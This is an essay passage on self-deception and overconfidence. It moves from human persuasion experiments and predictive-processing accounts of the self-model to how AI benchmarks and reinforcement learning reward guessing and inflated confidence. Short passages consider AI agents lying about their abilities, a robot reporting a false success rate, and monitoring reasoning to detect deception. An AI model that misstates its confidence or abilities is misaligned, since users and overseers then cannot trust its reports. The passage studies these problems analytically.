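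In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) paid some participants to judge their test performance accurately and others to convince a group that they had done well. Those who expected to persuade others overestimated their performance more. When they could look for information about how they had done, they searched in ways that made good news more likely.

Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, found the same kind of biased search when the subject was someone else. As Scientific American describes the study, participants watched videos of a man called Mark, who behaved well in some and badly in others, and then wrote about him. Some earned a bonus for making him seem likable. If the flattering videos came first, these participants stopped watching sooner. They came to like Mark more, and other people found their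 essays more convincing. People paid to make him seem unlikable showed a matching pattern. So people can reach a convenient false belief without lying to themselves, by ending their search while the evidence they have seen supports it.

### Whether believing makes people more convincing

To test whether confidence persuades, Schwardmann and van der Weele varied it at random. Before the meetings, each contestant saw a ball drawn from an urn of 20. For the top two, 15 balls were black and 5 were red, and for the others the numbers were reversed. On average, a quarter of contestants would therefore see a misleading ball, so two people with equally good results could end up with different levels of confidence.

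Each contestant then sat opposite four employers in turn and told each one, in a single sentence, the percentage chance that they had been in the top two. The employers, whose pay depended on accuracy, then made their own estimates of that chance. For every extra point of a contestant's private confidence, the employers' estimates rose by about 0.32 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). Controlling for the percentage that contestants said aloud reduced the effect only to 0.29, so most of it seems to have come from something other than the number, such as the contestant's face or voice.

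This is the best evidence for Trivers's hypothesis, because it suggests that private confidence shows even when people can say whatever they like. But a black ball is good news, so it may have made people more cheerful as well as more confident. The benefit of self-deception was also small. Expecting to persuade someone raised confidence by 4.2 points in the first experiment and 6.4 in the second. Multiplying these by 0.32 gives an employer's estimate only 1.3 to 2 points higher.

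Soldà and colleagues also found some evidence that added confidence made people more persuasive.

Debating competitions offer a test outside the laboratory, although of beliefs about public issues rather than about oneself. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed debaters at four international tournaments, 473 in all, who were randomly assigned to argue for or against a motion. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters rated factual claims that favored their side as about 7 points more likely to be true than their opponents did. Those arguing for the motion also expected that side to win in other rooms about 6 points more often than those arguing against it did. An hour of debate did not bring the two sides' beliefs closer together, and raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. The effects were about a fifth of the average size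 in laboratory studies.

Debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side got higher scores from the judges. That might be because conviction persuades, but someone who already believes in a motion has probably heard more arguments for it, and would debate better for that reason.

Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the same data in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, and the main findings held up. They could not check the result about scores, because releasing the scores would have identified individual debaters. They also found that people arguing for a motion changed their factual beliefs by 9.3 points on average, while people arguing against one showed no clear change. Both sides had the same need to persuade the judges, so Trivers's hypothesis doesn't explain this difference.

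### Bluffing instead of believing

If people can fake confidence well, they don't need to feel it. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, had 100 students each record two short videos, one describing a real news story and the other a made-up one. The students earned $10 for a video if a viewer believed it. They expected viewers to believe 67 percent of the true videos and 51 percent of the false ones, but viewers believed 56 percent of the true ones and 52 percent of the false ones.

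A sincere false claim should sound like the truth, so these figures give a rough estimate of the advantage of sincerity, about 4 points. If Nina had the same advantage, believing her claim would earn her $40 more than lying and save her the $20 of strain, so the belief would be worthwhile only if it cost her less than $60 elsewhere.

The students estimated fairly accurately how convincing their lies would be but overestimated how convincing the truth would be, which could make them tell the truth even when a lie would work almost as well. In another experiment, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia paid twice as much for a convincing lie as for a convincing truth, and only 33 percent of students chose to lie. When pay no longer depended on convincing anyone, 81 percent did. Fear of being disbelieved clearly held people back. But many people probably also dislike lying, because with double pay a lie would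 have earned more on average even at the success rates the earlier students had expected (51 percent for lies and 67 percent for truths).

Defenders of Trivers's hypothesis can reply that a stranger watching a 30-second video is unusually easy to fool. Schwardmann and van der Weele point out that people outside the laboratory try to deceive spouses, recruiters and loan officers, who may be much better at noticing deception. A recruiter can ask follow-up questions, and an old friend knows how someone normally behaves. The most important unknown in the argument is how much self-deception helps to persuade people like these.

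### When listeners adjust or find out

Listeners could learn to discount confidence. If an employer knows that applicants overrate themselves by 12 points on average, she can subtract 12 points from every self-rating. Applicants would still have an incentive to overrate themselves, because anyone who rated themselves accurately would be judged 12 points too low.

Overconfidence may therefore persist even though it produces no net gain. The employers in Munich had to give their four contestants estimates that added up to 200 percent, so any gain for one contestant came at the others' expense.

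Training might help listeners more than a flat discount would. In a third of the Munich sessions, employers first took a three-minute lesson on signs of lying, such as fidgeting and fast breathing. Their estimates followed contestants' real results and did not clearly respond to confidence. But by chance, very few contestants in these sessions drew a misleading ball, so the data can barely separate the effect of confidence from that of ability. Schwardmann and van der Weele consider the result hard to interpret.

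Overconfidence can also damage a person's reputation once others discover the truth. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier told Scientific American that it may backfire in the long run. Dufner and colleagues found correlations that fit this worry. Strangers viewed people who overrated themselves slightly more favorably, but acquaintances did not. However, Scientific American also describes a study of teenage boys in which overconfidence about athletic ability, but not about intelligence, predicted greater popularity over time.

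Von Hippel and Trivers reply that people forgive an honest mistake more easily than a lie. That helps Nina if her employer is angry about being deceived, but much less if he just needs someone who can interpret in Portuguese, because he will replace her whether or not she was sincere.

### Agents whose reasoning or claims can be checked

These experiments tested only people, but the inequality applies to any agent that has to persuade others. If the interviewer could read Nina's thoughts, a lie would fail, and honesty would become her best alternative to believing the claim. Believing it would then be worthwhile if it cost her less than $200 elsewhere, up from $120. Readable reasoning can therefore give an agent more reason to believe something false about itself, as long as the reader looks only for signs of lying.

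A reader who also sees how the belief arose can judge the agent's claim better. The people who wrote about Mark stopped watching when they had seen enough to suit them, and a record of an agent's searches could show that the agent stopped searching in the same way. The reader could then discount the agent's confidence even though the agent was sincere.

Checking the claim removes the benefit of overconfidence. If the interviewer gives Nina a Portuguese test, her conviction can't raise her score, and she is left with the drawbacks of the false belief. Schwardmann and van der Weele therefore expect overconfidence to be most common where ability is hard to measure, competition is strong and success depends on persuasion. An AI agent has less to gain from overrating itself if customers can test it on sample tasks than if it wins work by describing its abilities.

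Part of Trivers's argument may not apply to AI agents. An agent that communicates only in text has no face or voice to give away a lie, and lying may take it no extra effort. If so, it could mislead others just as well by lying as by believing the falsehood, and the false belief would bring no advantage. Activity inside a model's network can also predict the model's success better than its output does, so an audience with access to that activity could ignore how confident the agent sounds.

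## False and simplified self-models in the control of action

Maya, Nina and the forgetful lawyer all misjudged their talents or their chances. But people also have a more basic self-model, which tracks where their limbs are, what they are attending to and who is acting. Some philosophers and neuroscientists argue that this model is inaccurate too, and one of them, Wanja Wiese, argues that people couldn't move without the inaccuracy.

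Much of this work relies on predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by predicting its inputs and reducing the errors in those predictions. Suppose a light flashes in a dark room, and a second flash seems to come from slightly further right. The philosophers Jakob Hohwy and John Michael (2017), in *Why should any body have a self?*, point out that ignoring the second impression would waste it, and trusting it completely would waste the first. The best estimate lies in between, closer to the more reliable impression. The same goes for combining a prediction with a signal from the senses:

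estimate = (wₚ × prediction + wₛ × signal) / (wₚ + wₛ)

The weights wₚ and wₛ are the brain's estimates of the precision, or reliability, of the prediction and the signal. If the prediction and the signal differ, the brain can revise the prediction, as it does in perception, or move the body so that the signal changes. Researchers call this account of movement active inference.

In predictive processing, a self-model can be inaccurate in three ways. It can leave things out, contain a false prediction about the body, or attribute many different actions to one stable self.

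### What the self-model leaves out

A brain that predicts what it will see needs some model of its body, because the body affects the view. For example, a light seems to go out when the observer blinks. But the model can be much simpler than the body and brain it represents.

Metzinger (2005), in *Précis*, a summary of his book *Being No One*, argues that the self-model leaves out, among other things, the fact that it is a model. A person can attend to an ache in her knee, but not to the earlier stages of processing that produced the feeling. Metzinger calls such a representation transparent because she looks through it and seems to be in direct contact with what it shows. When an organism has a transparent model of itself as a whole, it experiences being someone. In his view, organisms and self-models exist, but "no such things as selves exist in the world".

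He gives two reasons why this arrangement is useful. It saves computation, because the brain doesn't have to represent its own processing. It also keeps the organism in touch with its surroundings, when it might otherwise get lost in exploring how its experience comes about.

Some mental states are more transparent than others. People usually recognize a thought as something they have produced, which lets them notice that it may be wrong. They find this much harder with bodily sensations. In a lucid dream, the dreamer knows that the room around her isn't real but still takes her dreamed self to be real.

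Leaving out the processing is a simplification that does no harm when someone reaches for a cup. It leads to error when she relies on the apparent directness. Metzinger complains that many philosophers have concluded from the feeling of direct contact that people can't be wrong about their own experience. The manager who promotes his friends may make the same mistake about his motives, failing to check them because he feels that he simply sees why he chose his friends.

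Metzinger's readers still feel like selves after finishing his book. Their transparent self-model is unchanged, though they now have a more accurate belief about it. They can presumably reach for a cup as well as before, so the simple model is just as useful without the belief that it is the whole truth.

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano gives a similar account of attention, the process by which the brain handles some signals in more depth than others. He proposes that the brain keeps a rough sketch of attention, called the attention schema, and that people are describing this sketch when they say they are aware of something. *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024) compares the sketch to the brain's model of the arm. The brain needs that model to control the arm, and attention also moves and, in a sense, takes hold of things.

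*The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Taylor Webb, 2015) describes other uses of the sketch. A dieter who understands how attention affects behavior knows not to stay next to the dessert tray at a party. Someone on safari who notices a lion watching her closely knows to get back in the car.

For these purposes the sketch has to be right about what attention is on, how it tends to move and what usually follows. It can leave out the nerve cells because, as the review *Bayesian theories of consciousness* (2021) explains, controlling attention doesn't take a fully detailed representation of it. Webb and Graziano argue that attention is complex and variable, that the brain must control it, and that efficient control requires a model, and they infer from this that the sketch exists. This is a good reason to expect a simple model, but not a distorted one. "I'm aware of the apple" is a fair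 summary of what is happening. The speaker is mistaken only if she also concludes that something leaves her head and touches the apple.

### Reaching for a pencil

*Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations* (Wiese, 2017) makes a stronger claim, that some misrepresentation is necessary for movement. Wiese starts from an idea William James defended in 1890, that thinking of a movement's effects sets off the movement. This idea raises two problems. People can imagine reaching for something without doing it, and if the thought of a moving hand starts the movement, the sight of the hand lying still should stop it. Wiese argues that active inference solves both.

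Suppose a woman wants to pick up a pencil that lies 30 centimeters from her hand.

1. Her brain predicts what she would see and feel if her arm were already stretching toward the pencil.
2. Signals from her eyes, muscles and joints show that the arm is still, so there is a prediction error.
3. If the brain gave those signals their proper weight, it would drop the prediction and the arm would stay where it was. Just before a movement, it gives them less weight than their reliability deserves.
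4. The prediction survives and travels down to the spinal cord, where nerve cells compare it with the actual state of the muscles. The mismatch triggers a reflex that contracts them.
5. The hand moves until the signals match the prediction, which is now true.

If she only imagines reaching, the brain also reduces the weight of the errors in the spinal cord, and the reflex doesn't fire.

Suppose the hand is at rest at 0 centimeters and the prediction is 30. If the signals have nine times the weight of the prediction, the estimate is (1 × 30 + 9 × 0) / 10 = 3 centimeters, which is close to the hand's resting position. If the prediction has nine times the weight of the signals, the estimate is 27 centimeters, and the muscles start to move the hand toward that position. When the hand reaches 27, the same calculation gives 29.7, so the hand keeps moving until it reaches the pencil.

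The falsehood Wiese defends is the low weight in the third step. The signals from a resting arm are as clear as ever, but the brain treats them as unreliable. He argues that this is neither a lucky accident, because it happens before every movement, nor a side effect, because the movement depends on it. With accurate weights, the woman couldn't move unless her brain became even more confident in its predictions.

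An agent that senses its own actions more accurately may misjudge what caused them. In a 2003 experiment, people felt a force and then tried to reproduce it. They pressed too hard with their own finger but matched the force well when they used a joystick to control a robot. Wiese explains this by saying that the brain gives sensation less weight during movement, so people feel their own pressing less. People with schizophrenia do better at this task. Harriet Brown and colleagues simulated an agent that gave its sensations a high weight and could move because it had even more confidence in its predictions. It felt its own force more accurately but wrongly inferred that something outside was pushing back, which the researchers compare to a delusion.

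Many researchers instead think the sensation weakens because the brain uses a copy of its command to the muscles to predict what the movement will feel like, and people feel predictable sensations less strongly. Wiese replies that people who are moving also feel an experimenter's touch less strongly, even though the copied command could not predict that touch.

Wiese also discusses why people can't tickle themselves. In a 1999 study, people's own touch tickled more when a robot disturbed or delayed it, as the rival explanation predicts. In a 2015 study, people didn't notice the disturbances, and the touch tickled no more than usual. Wiese takes this to mean that attention matters more than predictability. But to explain the 1999 result, he has to add that a visible robot makes the brain more confident in its prediction of the movement, and he accepts that this may need more testing.

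All these experiments measure how strongly people feel things while they move. They support the idea that the brain reduces sensation during movement, but they are weaker evidence that a movement starts from a prediction. Without that second claim, the theory no longer implies that the brain must reduce sensation in order to move.

### A goal in the form of a belief

The brain's prediction that the arm is already stretching out is false when the brain makes it, but it may not be a false belief. Wiese compares it to wanting a cup of hot tea, which involves representing a situation that doesn't exist yet but isn't an error. He leaves the question open because, in active inference, the same representation is used both to perceive a movement and to intend it.

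A thermostat has a similar ambiguity. A simple heating system and the muscle in active inference follow the same rule:

heating = k × (temperature setting − measured temperature)

pull = k × (predicted position − sensed position)

It would be odd to call a thermostat mistaken when it is set to 20 degrees and the room is colder, because no part of it uses 20 degrees as the present temperature. An engineer could still describe the setting as a prediction that the room is already at 20 degrees. The heater would work exactly as before, but under that description the thermostat would be wrong on every cold morning.

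We can tell whether a prediction is a goal or a belief by checking whether the rest of the agent treats it as a fact. The woman reaching for the pencil doesn't close her fingers before her hand arrives, and if a colleague asks where her hand is, she can say that it is by the keyboard, so her prediction works almost entirely as a goal.

The low weight on her sensations is a better candidate for a real error because it affects what she believes. If it makes people misjudge how hard they are pressing, its effect isn't limited to starting the movement. Wiese uses the same finding against the objection that the weight only switches sensations off, since people still feel the force and the signals must therefore get through.

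But the brain can reduce a signal's influence without misrepresenting the signal, just as a man who covers one ear to hear a phone call hasn't formed a false belief about the noise in the street. The philosopher Andy Clark made a similar objection to Wiese, saying it is strange to call the weights wrong if the brain sets them in the way that is best for acting. Wiese answers that they are best for acting and still don't match the real noise in the signals. A weight can be wrong only if the brain uses it to record how reliable a signal is, and not just to set how much influence the signal has. The misjudged force suggests that the brain uses the weights at least partly to record reliability.

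Even if the weight is false, a system with an accurate self-model could move just as well. It would store the position of the hand (0 centimeters) and the target (30 centimeters) separately, and pull in proportion to the difference. The robot Starfish does something similar when it uses an accurate model of its body to plan how to walk. Wiese's argument therefore depends on the human brain using one representation for both the position and the target, so that it can't store them separately. McKay and Efferson ask for this kind of constraint when someone proposes a useful false belief, and neuroscientists can look for the one Wiese names.

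The distinction between a goal and a belief also applies to ordinary optimism. Suppose a consultant says, "I'll finish the report by Friday." If she works late to meet that deadline but promises the client the report for the following Wednesday, she is using the sentence as a goal. If she buys a nonrefundable train ticket for Friday evening, she is using it as a forecast. She would give the same answer in both cases if a survey asked her when she would finish. An AI agent's statement that it will complete a task is ambiguous in the same way, and one way to tell which is meant is to check whether the agent makes plans that would fail if the statement were false.

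### One self behind many actions

Perhaps the most familiar part of anyone's self-model is a single person who does the acting and stays much the same from year to year. Hohwy and Michael explain this as another inference, like inferring the seasons from snow, blossom and falling leaves, which people predict better if they assume a slower-changing cause behind them. A person who keeps leaving parties early must similarly infer why. She may be becoming introverted or depressed, or the parties may have got worse, and her later behavior will favor one of these explanations.

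Hohwy and Michael treat the self as the lasting internal causes of a person's behavior, such as traits, desires and habits. The philosopher David Hume looked inward for a self and reported finding only particular perceptions, such as heat, cold, love or pain. Hohwy and Michael answer that he was looking at too short a timescale, much as someone who watched only the day's weather would miss the seasons.

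Someone who loves ice cream shouldn't change her view of herself because she skipped it one summer day. But if she ignores too many exceptions, her self-model stops predicting what she does. Hohwy and Michael expect a useful self-model to be fairly accurate because its function is to predict. They also count it as a strength of their theory that it allows for people being wrong about themselves, but they don't think the unified self is an illusion.

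The self-model also changes what it describes. Children learn how the people around them think and act, and then become more like them. They also come to fit what adults expect of them. A person who is called generous may live up to the description. A false belief about herself can therefore become true because she holds it, a benefit that an accurate self-model couldn't provide in the same way.

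Only some false beliefs about oneself become true by being believed. Hohwy and Michael describe a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. Experimenters instructed her right hemisphere to get up and leave the room, then asked her left hemisphere, which controls speech, what she was doing. She said she was going to get a soda, and then got one. Her statement became true as a plan, but it was still a false explanation of why she had stood up. People's beliefs about themselves can change what they do next, but not the causes of what they have already done, and do little to give them skills such as fluency in Portuguese.

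Metzinger denies that selves exist, and Hohwy and Michael say that they do, but they disagree less than this suggests. Metzinger is denying that there is an independent thing with an unchanging core, and Hohwy and Michael don't believe in that either. A woman who signs up for a pension is relying on her wants being roughly stable, which may well be true, rather than on having an unchanging core.

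The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2024), in *The Active Self*, part of his series *Intuitive Self-Models*, thinks that part of the ordinary self-model is false. His explanation starts with surprise. People soon learn to predict a rock they handle, and they stop paying attention to the unpredictable specks on an untuned television. A live mouse keeps surprising them in ways that matter. Byrnes argues that people treat their own surprise as a property of the mouse, as if the unpredictability were inside it. If they can predict that its unpredictable movements will end at the cheese, they say that the mouse wants the cheese.

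People then find the same pattern in their own minds. Ideas and plans they couldn't have predicted occur to them, and these tend to lead to certain results. So they infer that something inside them wants those results and decides how to get them, and that nothing else fully determines it. Byrnes calls this the Active Self. He argues that nothing in the brain corresponds to it, because the decisions come from mechanisms that themselves have causes.

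Byrnes also points out that people disagree about where in the body their decisions happen. Most of his readers will feel that they happen in the head, but the Roman poet Lucretius placed the mind in the chest, and Byrnes found some support for the claim that Japanese tradition put it below the navel. If people directly felt where their decisions came from, they would presumably agree.

Byrnes says a person's self-model has made "hundreds of millions of correct predictions" over their lifetime, but it also has blind spots. For example, a man trying to quit smoking might remember that there is a cigarette at the bottom of his father's bag. He empties the bag, takes the cigarette and puts everything else back. Afterward he says he did it without thinking, although he has just carried out a plan with several steps. He thinks of his desire to quit as his own and of the craving as something that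 came over him from outside, but Byrnes argues that both come from the same brain.

The error doesn't seem to help the smoker. If he knew that his own planning ability also worked for the craving, he would ask his father to keep cigarettes out of the house. The correct part of the model, which links his wishes to his likely actions, helps him the rest of the time, and he could keep that part without believing that his decisions have no causes. Byrnes argues from everyday experience and his view of how the brain learns, not from experiments on people with and without the belief. But his argument only requires the false part to be a simple summary that daily life rarely contradicts, even if it isn't useful.

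### How much accuracy a task demands

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman goes much further. Kaznatcheev and colleagues describe his view that perception is an interface that hides complexity irrelevant to the organism and needn't resemble what lies behind it. His favorite comparison is with the icons on a computer screen. A blue rectangular icon lets its user open a file that is neither blue nor rectangular.

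An invented example shows how useful perception could beat accurate perception. An animal drinks from pools that hold between one and six units of water, and the benefits are 0, 1, 5, 5, 1 and 0, because too much water is as bad as too little. Its eyes can produce only two sensations. If they mean "one to three units" and "four to six units", the average benefit is 2 for both, so they don't help the animal choose a pool. If they mean "good" (three or four units) and "bad" (everything else), the averages are 5 and 0.5. Animals that see benefits instead of amounts will leave more offspring.

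The result depends on the animal having only two sensations. An animal that could see all six amounts could learn which ones are good and do just as well. In the simulations by Hoffman's group that Kaznatcheev and colleagues cite, more accurate perception carried a penalty. The result also depends on the benefits staying the same. Suppose the benefits of the six amounts become 0, 0, 1, 1, 5 and 5 in hot weather. The animal that sees "good" and "bad" still goes to the pools with three or four units and gets 1. An animal that sees amounts can switch to the fuller pools and get about 3.7 on average. In evolutionary simulations, Marlene Berke and colleagues (2022) found that selection favored accurate perception when the same perceptual system had to serve changing goals.

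Physical action adds another constraint. Worden (2024), in *The Requirement for Cognition, in an Equation*, works out what an animal would have to compute to choose the best action every time. If d is what it senses and a is an action, the fittest animal takes the action with the highest value of:

f(d, a) = Σₛ P(s) P(d|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) v(s, s′)

In words, the animal considers every situation s it might be in, and weights each by how common it is and how likely it is to produce the sensations d. For each situation, it averages the value v of the possible next situations s′. The situation includes the animal's own body, which the brain also knows only through the senses.

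No brain could do this calculation in full, and often it doesn't need to. An animal with only two possible actions and a single sensation between 0 and 1 can use a rule such as "flee above 0.6" without representing the world at all. Worden argues that such rules stop working well when the senses and the possible actions are complex. His main example is moving around in three-dimensional space, where he concludes that the brain needs an internal model that respects the real geometry. His equation specifies only which action is best, so his conclusion depends on the claim that no simpler method would be good enough. That claim is plausible for climbing a tree.

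Physical tasks keep a self-model accurate about limbs, strength and reach, but leave much more room for error about motives. A woman whose brain overestimates the length of her arm by ten centimeters will reach for a pencil, close her fingers before they reach it, see that she has missed and try again. Picking up the pencil would not correct a false belief about why she wants it.

### Models that are right only about what matters

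Reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards, has a precise version of the question of how much a model can get wrong. A system that plans ahead uses a model to estimate what each action is worth:

value of action a in situation s = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward, p is the model's probability for each next situation, v is the value of being in that situation, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Christopher Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent if they give the same results in this calculation for a chosen set of decision rules and value functions, though the models can differ in every other way.

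A false self-model can pass this test. Suppose a robot carries cups of tea, drops half of them and delivers the rest full. According to its self-model, it never drops a cup, but every cup arrives half empty. If its owner cares only about how much tea arrives, the true and false models both give an average of half a cup, so the robot will choose correctly between carrying the tea and using a trolley.

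Now suppose the owner starts to mind breakages, and a broken cup is as bad as losing two cups of tea. Carrying a cup is now worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so the robot should leave the tea in the kitchen. The robot's false self-model, according to which it breaks nothing, was harmless while breakages didn't matter, but now it leads the robot to estimate the value at 0.5 and keep carrying.

Grimm and colleagues proved that the more decision rules and value functions a model has to work for, the fewer models qualify, until only the true model is left. DeepMind's MuZero (2020) learned to predict only rewards, good moves and the value of positions, so its internal states didn't have to resemble a board. It still matched the best earlier program at Go, chess and shogi without knowing the rules in advance.

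### What a capable agent must know about itself

This suggests that general ability should force accuracy, and Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a version of this in *General agents contain world models* (2025). Their agent lives in an environment that it can fully observe and that follows fixed probabilities. It receives goals made of up to n steps, and for every such goal its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. They showed that anyone who can watch which goals it pursues can recover the probability p that a given action leads to a given result, with an error of at most:

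√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, suppose p is 0.5 and the agent always does at least 80 percent as well as possible, so δ is 0.2. The error is then at most about 11 percentage points if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and about 6 if it can handle 201. There is no such guarantee for agents that only have to achieve immediate results.

An observer can use a series of bets to infer the success rate implied by a robot's choices. The robot first chooses whether to aim for its gripper to lift a cup at most 60 times in 100 attempts or more than 60 times. The observer then raises the number. If the robot switches goals at around 70, it is acting as if the gripper works about 70 percent of the time, even if it reports a different rate.

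So the theorem does cover facts about the agent's body that affect the results of its actions. The chance that the gripper lifts the cup, for example, depends on the robot as well as the cup. But the theorem doesn't cover how the agent makes decisions, what its motives are or how it would behave under pressure, unless these are part of the environment it has to predict. A robot could be excellent at reaching any goal and still describe its reasons falsely.

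It also guarantees only that an observer can recover the information. A system can contain information that it doesn't use when it judges itself. The robot might act as if its gripper works 70 percent of the time but tell a customer who asks that it works 95 percent of the time.

The theorem is also limited in that its agent never has to decide whether a goal is worth attempting, so it can overestimate its chances at every goal and still pursue each one in the best way. Its confidence would matter if it could delegate to a stronger helper. Suppose the helper succeeds 90 percent of the time, and the agent must do at least 80 percent as well as possible, which here means a success rate of at least 72 percent. If the agent would succeed only 40 percent of the time, it has to recognize that the helper is better and delegate. If it would succeed 75 percent of the time, it can wrongly believe that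 it is better than the helper, do the work itself and still meet the standard.

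## Whether AI training rewards accurate self-assessment

General ability doesn't guarantee that an agent will judge its own chances of success correctly, but training might if it directly rewards accurate self-assessment. Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then refine its behavior, often with reinforcement learning. They compare versions by their scores on standard tests.

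Pretraining rewards well-calibrated probabilities. If a model gives certain continuations a 90 percent chance and they turn up 70 percent of the time, lowering its estimate would improve its score. These are predictions about text, not about the model itself, but the calibration seems to carry over to answering questions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reports that models fresh from pretraining are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that later training makes their calibration worse even when it makes their answers more accurate.

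### Why guessing scores better than admitting doubt

Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models under this scoring to students who bluff in exams. A model with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt. Guessing still scores higher on average when the chance is only 1 percent.

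Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) checked ten influential tests in a later version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses graders to score replies to real user requests. Under its instructions, graders would probably score "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains factual errors.

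A penalty for wrong answers sets a threshold that the chance of success must exceed for an attempt to be worthwhile, as the cost of parts did for Rosa's clocks. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and "I don't know" earns 0, the threshold is L / (1 + L), which is 50 percent for a one-point penalty, 75 percent for three points and 90 percent for nine.

Scoring can change what a model says without changing what it believes about itself. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions, once without mentioning scoring and once with an instruction to make their best guess because only correct answers earned credit.

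| Model | Scoring mentioned? | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | No | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | No | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When nobody mentioned scoring, GPT-5-mini answered 37 percent of the questions and got 43 percent of those right. When told to guess, it answered almost everything. If its original answers stayed the same, only about 9 percent of the extra ones were right. So it had been fairly good at picking out the questions it would get wrong, but its answers in the guessing round didn't show this. Its knowledge was the same in both rounds, and presumably so was its estimate of what it knew. o4-mini guesses either way, so its results don't show whether it knows its limits.

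Models also seem to be overconfident when the scoring rewards caution. Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. With one exception, the models declined more questions as the penalty rose. But at penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. They either overestimated their chances of being right or estimated them correctly but failed to apply the scoring rule.

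Scoring also affects which improvements developers keep. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple fix in which the model answers each question twice and says "I don't know" if the answers disagree. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28 to 9 percent, but its right answers also fell, from 71 to 61 percent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the fix.

### What training on right answers does to confidence

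In the most common kind of reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model attempts questions with checkable answers, and training makes the successful responses more likely. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average reward is p, whatever confidence it states. The reward therefore favors neither accurate nor inaccurate statements of confidence.

Confidence can still change as a side effect. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets covering subjects such as trivia, science and math.

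| Test | | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar questions | Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | After training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | Before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| | After training | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |

After training, the calibration error equals the share of wrong answers on both tests, and the model's confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that said "100 percent" every time would produce the same figures. Before training, its stated confidence was about 93 percent. On similar questions, its ability rose more than its confidence, so its calibration error shrank. On the other sets, its ability hardly changed, so the extra confidence made its self-assessment worse.

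In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained another small model, Qwen3-8B, on math problems, and its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. This seems to be the probability the model gave to its own words, not a confidence it stated. Ma and colleagues attribute the rise to the form of the reward. For each question, the model's average reward is the total probability it puts on correct responses. It can get the maximum by putting all its probability on one correct response, and spreading that probability over several correct responses brings no extra reward, so training makes the model more predictable.

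Someone can be predictable without believing they are right. A man who always misspells "accommodate" the same way may suspect that he has it wrong. When Ma and colleagues had the model state its confidence on five math tests, its calibration error fell from 0.435 before training to 0.372 after, while its accuracy rose from 46.4 to 57.4 percent. So training on right answers reliably makes models' wording more predictable, but it makes their stated confidence less accurate mainly on unfamiliar kinds of question.

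It isn't clear why stated confidence rises when the reward ignores it. One possible reason is that a model usually states its confidence after writing out reasoning that commits it to an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a finding that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. If training teaches a model to argue firmly for one answer, its stated confidence may rise. This explanation fits the results but needs a direct test.

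Some training methods push confidence up even when the reward favors honesty. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) studied Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method that compares several responses to the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. This division pushes the model's confidence up.

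Suppose an event happens 70 percent of the time, and a group contains two predictions, an honest 70 percent and an overconfident 90 percent. Each prediction is scored by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. On average, the honest prediction maximizes this score.

| Lead of the 90 percent prediction | If the event happens (70%) | If it doesn't (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
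| Original score | +0.25 | −1.10 | −0.15 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | +2 | −2 | +0.8 |

The honest prediction does better under the original score because the overconfident one loses heavily when the event doesn't happen. After the division, a heavy loss counts no more than a slight gain, so the overconfident prediction does better because the event usually happens.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on simulated questions in 20 categories with known probabilities. With the division, GRPO pushed the predictions to 1 percent in every category with a true probability below 50 percent and to 99 percent in every category above it. The calibration error was 0.24 with the division and less than 0.01 without it. When they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real gene experiments, the error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. In both tests, the models trained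 with and without the division were right about which outcome was more likely at rates within a percentage point of each other, so overconfidence did not make them more accurate. These models predicted outside events, but developers can train a model to predict its own success in the same way.

### A reward that honesty maximizes

Damani and colleagues also trained the model with a reward that depends on its stated confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

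reward = y − (q − y)²

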